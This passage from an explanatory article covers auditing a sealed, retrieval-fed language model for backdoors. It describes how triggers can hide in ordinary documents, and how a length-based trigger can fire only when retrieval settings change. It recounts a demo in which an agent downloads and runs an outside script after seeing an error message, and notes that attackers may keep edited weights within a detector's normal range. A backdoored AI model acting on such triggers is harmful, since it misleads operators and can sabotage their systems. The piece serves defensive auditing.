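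That assumption about other backdoors may be too pessimistic, but nobody has measured the real figure. A backdoor learned from poisoned data can spread its changes over many layers, but the detector examines only the last feed-forward layer. An attacker who knows the five measurements could also try to keep the edited neurons within the normal range, as Khilar's simulated attacker suppressed the trigger's score.

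## What should an audit cover when a sealed model reads documents?

An audit should cover the model, its corpus and its retrieval system together. A weight scan may miss a backdoor, and the trigger may be in a document that looks harmless. Whether the backdoor activates also depends on what the search retrieves, so a clean result applies only to the combination that the auditor tested.

Checking the model is enough only if the check can show that the weights are clean, since no document can activate a backdoor that isn't there. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. The detectors tested so far miss some edits even in the laboratory.

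Checking only the documents fails because the auditor doesn't know which text triggers the backdoor. In a Lazarus demonstration described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, an agent repaired a web server normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent tried to download and run an outside script. A reviewer would have no reason to reject a document containing that error message, and a technical archive may contain it hundreds of times.

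Both checks are still worth doing. An owner who can do only one should check the weights, because they don't change and the check doesn't have to be repeated. But even two good checks can miss a backdoor that depends on how the system passes documents to the model. Suppose a backdoor activates when the input exceeds 10,000 tokens. If the system retrieves five 800-token chunks per question, the documents add only 4,000 tokens. If an engineer raises the setting to 20 chunks, the documents add 16,000 tokens and the backdoor activates, even though the weights and documents haven't changed.

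### Three arrangements

How much an audit can establish depends on what the model is allowed to read.

| Arrangement | Who can deliver a trigger | What an audit can establish | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Operators, knowingly or not; whoever writes the system instructions; the model itself, in an earlier answer | An upper bound on the payload rate for the kinds of question tested | When the weights, the instructions or the kinds of question change |
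| Fixed, vetted corpus | The same people, plus anyone who wrote or edited a document before the owner froze the corpus | How the model responds to every passage alone and to common combinations, for the questions tested | Also when a document or the search software changes |
| Live feed | The same people, plus anyone whose text can enter the feed, such as journalists or senders of email | How the system behaved with the documents that had arrived by the time of the audit | When the first new document arrives, for any question that retrieves it |

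Removing retrieval gives the longest-lasting audit result, but the model then has no access to the owner's files. A fixed corpus is a reasonable compromise for manuals or closed case files. It works poorly for news and server logs, which are valuable because they are current.

An owner who needs new documents could release them in weekly batches, turning the live feed into a series of fixed corpora. If 1,000 passages of 500 tokens arrive each day, a week's batch contains 7,000 passages. Testing each passage 27 times would be enough to catch a backdoor that responds to about one triggered passage in ten. This would take 94.5 million tokens and cost about $95 at $1 per million, plus the cost of the questions and answers. The model's information would be up to a week old, and the tests wouldn't cover every combination of new and older passages.

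### Provenance and the trusted original

The audit should begin with a record of what the owner has sealed. NVIDIA lists every file in a model with its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and puts one digital signature on the whole bundle. The signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), provides a general framework for signing models. The owner should also record the chat template, since it may insert the computer's date into the system instructions.

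A signature shows only that the files haven't changed since somebody signed them. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the backdoor along with the rest of the model. Agencies from eight countries give a similar warning about data in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026. A hash can confirm that a dataset matches the published version, but it can't reveal changes made before publication.

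For each document, the owner should record the source, the hash, the date it entered the corpus and who could edit it. These records won't identify a trigger, but they show how many people could have planted one and which files to remove if one of those people turns out to be untrustworthy.

The auditor then compares the weights with those of a trusted original. The right original isn't always obvious. Cisco notes that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, while others use Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own. A comparison with the wrong one would show differences almost everywhere, which would hide a small edit. Even a comparison with the right one would miss a backdoor that was already in the original.

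### Paired tests

A paired test asks the same question twice and changes one thing in the context. Suppose an operator asks whether a pump passed its last inspection, and the retrieved report records a failure. The auditor could run these versions.

| Version | Expected answer | What another answer could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | Failed | A payload or an ordinary mistake |
| No report | The model doesn't know | The model is guessing or answering from its weights |
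| Supplier's name replaced | Failed | The name affects the verdict |
| Report changed to say "passed" | Passed | The model is ignoring the report |
| Same report under another inspector's name | Failed | The source affects the verdict |
| Original report plus harmless filler | Failed | The length of the input affects the verdict |

The last two versions adapt controls from *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which is about finding the part of an agent's history that caused a failure. One control keeps the text the same but changes its source, and the other replaces the text with inert text of the same length.

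The auditor has to switch off the search and reuse the stored passages, because otherwise an edit can change which passages the model gets and make the results misleading. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) reports experiments comparing repaired and deliberately corrupted entries in a model's memory store. When the search ran again on a set of arithmetic problems, it retrieved the same entries only about 1% of the time. Accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points with the repairs and 4.2 with the corruptions, so the repairs seemed to do harm. With the retrieved entries held fixed, accuracy was 80.0% with the repairs and 78.7% with the corruptions.

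*CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search tools choose which sources to cite, provides a more careful procedure. The researchers replayed stored searches with live search disabled. Before each run, a program compared the edited transcript with the original and stopped the test if anything other than the intended edit had changed. All 452 runs passed this check.

Single answers are poor evidence, because small edits can affect a model for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The researchers compared rates over repeated runs, classing an edit as effective if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and ineffective if it changed by 15 or less.

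Those thresholds would be too coarse for an audit, because a backdoor that responds to 10% of triggered passages would count as ineffective. If the auditor ran each version 50 times, there would be a 99.5% chance of seeing such a backdoor's payload at least once. But more tests produce more false alarms. If the auditor compares versions of 10,000 harmless passages and each comparison has a 5% false alarm rate, about 500 will look suspicious by chance. The auditor should repeat those comparisons with fresh runs before drawing conclusions.

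The closest existing defence is *AgentSentry* (2026), which replays an agent's step in four versions, pairing either the user's real request or a neutral substitute with either the original tool output or a cleaned copy. If the agent takes a harmful action under the substitute request and stops once the output is cleaned, the output is the likely cause. But AgentSentry was built to catch prompt injections. Cleaning that removes only instructions would leave a trigger such as an ordinary supplier's name in both copies, so the comparison would show no difference.

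### What a changed answer shows

Retrieval is meant to change a model's answers, so a change after adding or replacing a passage isn't suspicious in itself. Even an absurd change may only mean that the model relies on its sources. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers gave models invented medical evidence in which a word such as "toaster" replaced a treatment. After about six mentions, the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B consistently represented the toaster as a real medical intervention, even without a backdoor.

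Models can also detect the edit. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered values in retrieved passages to test whether models answered from the passage or from memory. Some answers gave both values and included a warning that the source looked wrong. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters produced such an answer, and only one came from a model with 7 billion, but they made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5 14B. A current model may be even better at detecting altered reports, so an auditor should avoid edits that contradict well-known facts.

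The most informative result is a change in the answer when the relevant facts stay the same. If changing only the supplier's name changes the model's verdict on a pump from fail to pass, the name has affected a verdict that it shouldn't affect. An ordinary bias could also cause this, since a supplier with a good reputation may have appeared in many favourable reports in the training data.

Running the same pairs on the trusted original can help separate the two explanations. Let *r*₁ be how often the suspect model wrongly says "passed" with the real supplier's name, and *r*₀ how often it does so with the replacement. Let *b*₁ and *b*₀ be the same rates for the original model. The change that the original can't account for is

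*D* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

For example, if the suspect model's rates were 60% and 5%, and the original's were 12% and 5%, *D* would be 55 − 7 = 48 percentage points. A gap that large would justify taking the model out of use while somebody investigates, but it wouldn't prove sabotage, because the owner may have fine-tuned the model on inspection records in which that supplier's pumps nearly always passed.

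To find the cause, the auditor could replace half of the passage with neutral text, see which half matters and repeat. About ten halvings reduce 800 tokens to one. A trigger that needs several tokens would stop working earlier, when a cut splits it, and the auditor would then know roughly where it is.

### Updates and logs

After each update to the corpus, the auditor should test the new passages alone and alongside the older ones that the search returns with them. Rerunning a fixed set of old questions is also useful, because a new passage can push an old one out of the results. It is useful to rerun them after any change to the chunk size, the embedding model or the number of passages retrieved, too.

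Logs make it possible to investigate a strange answer between audits. Each entry should contain the question, the full system instructions, the passages in the order the model received them, the hash of the weights, the sampling settings and the answer. Saving only the question and rerunning the search later isn't enough. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes earlier work that recreated an agent's state at 590 points by repeating the recorded steps. That work checked only the list of steps, so nobody knows whether the recreated states matched the originals.

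If researchers later publish a trigger for the model, an owner with complete logs can run a text search to find every answer it could have affected. The logs will contain confidential passages, so they need at least as much protection as the corpus.

The support for these steps varies widely.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and hash the files | Reliably detects changes after signing, but not earlier ones | Established, for that narrow purpose |
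| Compare weights with the original | Found backdoors in laboratory models, mostly small ones | Supported, with limits |
| Replay questions with stored passages | Worked in studies of citations and memory | Supported as a method, untested on backdoors |
| Swap names, sources and length | Similar tests exist for prompt injection and agent failures | Proposal |
| Compare the swaps with the original model | No direct test | Proposal |
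| Retest after corpus updates | Follows from how triggers work, but no direct test | Proposal |
| Log every answer with its passages | Makes exact replay possible, but no measured effect on backdoors | Proposal |

Research on agents has a similar gap. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard applies to a particular attack, but only 278 (42%) were based on a direct test.

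### What sealing still limits

Sealing a model greatly reduces what a backdoor's payload can do, though it doesn't remove the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues point out that even in an agent, ordinary prose does nothing unless the surrounding program recognises it as an action. A sealed model's answers are never actions, so they can only cause harm through a person who believes or uses them. It therefore matters whether that person can check the answers.

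The pump inspection is an easy case to check. If the model's answer is that the pump passed, an operator who opens the report can see in a minute that it failed, but the error goes unnoticed if nobody looks. In the earlier worked example, about four answers in 1,000 contained the payload. If operators open the source for one answer in ten, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one of the four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. It would be better to check every answer on which a safety decision depends.

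Code is much harder to check. *AI sleeper agents*, a post about the two standard test backdoors, notes that security flaws in code can be hard to spot. Suppose an operator asks a sealed model for a function that lets staff search customer records. The function returns the right records and passes every test the operator runs, but its permission check leaves out one rarely used type of account. An automated code scanner may miss this because it has no information about who should have access. Finding the flaw could require a security specialist, and the review might take longer than writing the function by hand.

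Once the operator installs that code on a server, the seal no longer limits the harm, because the code can do whatever the server allows. An owner who uses a sealed model for programming should therefore treat its code like code from an unknown contractor, with an independent review and as few permissions as possible.

### Official guidance and its critics

Microsoft's November 2026 recommendations accompany the Lazarus research. Zeng and colleagues advise companies that distribute models to scan each one with AI agents, compare it with its declared base model and display its origin and audit status before anyone can download it. They advise users to prefer traceable releases, limit what agents can do, log their actions and require approval for important ones. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft also recommends repeating the comparison with the base model after every update, running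 generated code in isolation and restricting outbound network traffic.

A sealed model takes no actions, so it already meets most of the advice about permissions. The advice about the origin of the weights still applies, and so does the warning that a passed audit is evidence but not a guarantee. But Zeng and colleagues don't mention the document store in either of their lists, and it is the part most likely to change when the model is sealed.

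Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper that recommends establishing where an open-weight model came from before testing how it behaves. The companies argue that no amount of behavioural testing can establish what a file is. If a model has no signature, the owner should record its integrity as an open risk. The article also reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor.

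Government guidance pays more attention to data. The eight-country guidance recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, and says organisations should quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that in May 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that external data sources give attackers more ways into an agent. The draft Cyber AI Profile from the US standards institute NIST extends supplier checks to the origin and integrity of data, according to National Law Review. These documents support vetting a corpus, but a harmless document that happens to contain a trigger could pass all of these checks.

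Guidance on responding to incidents can exclude backdoors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. An owner who sees a strange answer may not know at first whether a backdoor caused it, so the owner's response plan would need to cover both possibilities.

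In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam accepts that organisations should prepare for backdoors but says Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He objects that Microsoft's announcement recommends AI auditors without giving detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for use at scale. The research paper does give error rates, but they come from laboratory edits to three base models, so they don't fully answer his objection. He also notes that a scanner that catches experimental edits might miss a backdoor designed to evade it. His colleague Gabrielle Hempel is more sympathetic to the warning and argues that good behaviour in tests has never been enough reason to trust software.

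Kirkwood's concern about cost matters less for a sealed model than for a public repository. A repository has to scan thousands of uploads, so even a low false alarm rate would create a lot of work. The owner of one sealed model could run several of the two-hour audits that Zeng and colleagues tested and have a specialist investigate every alarm.
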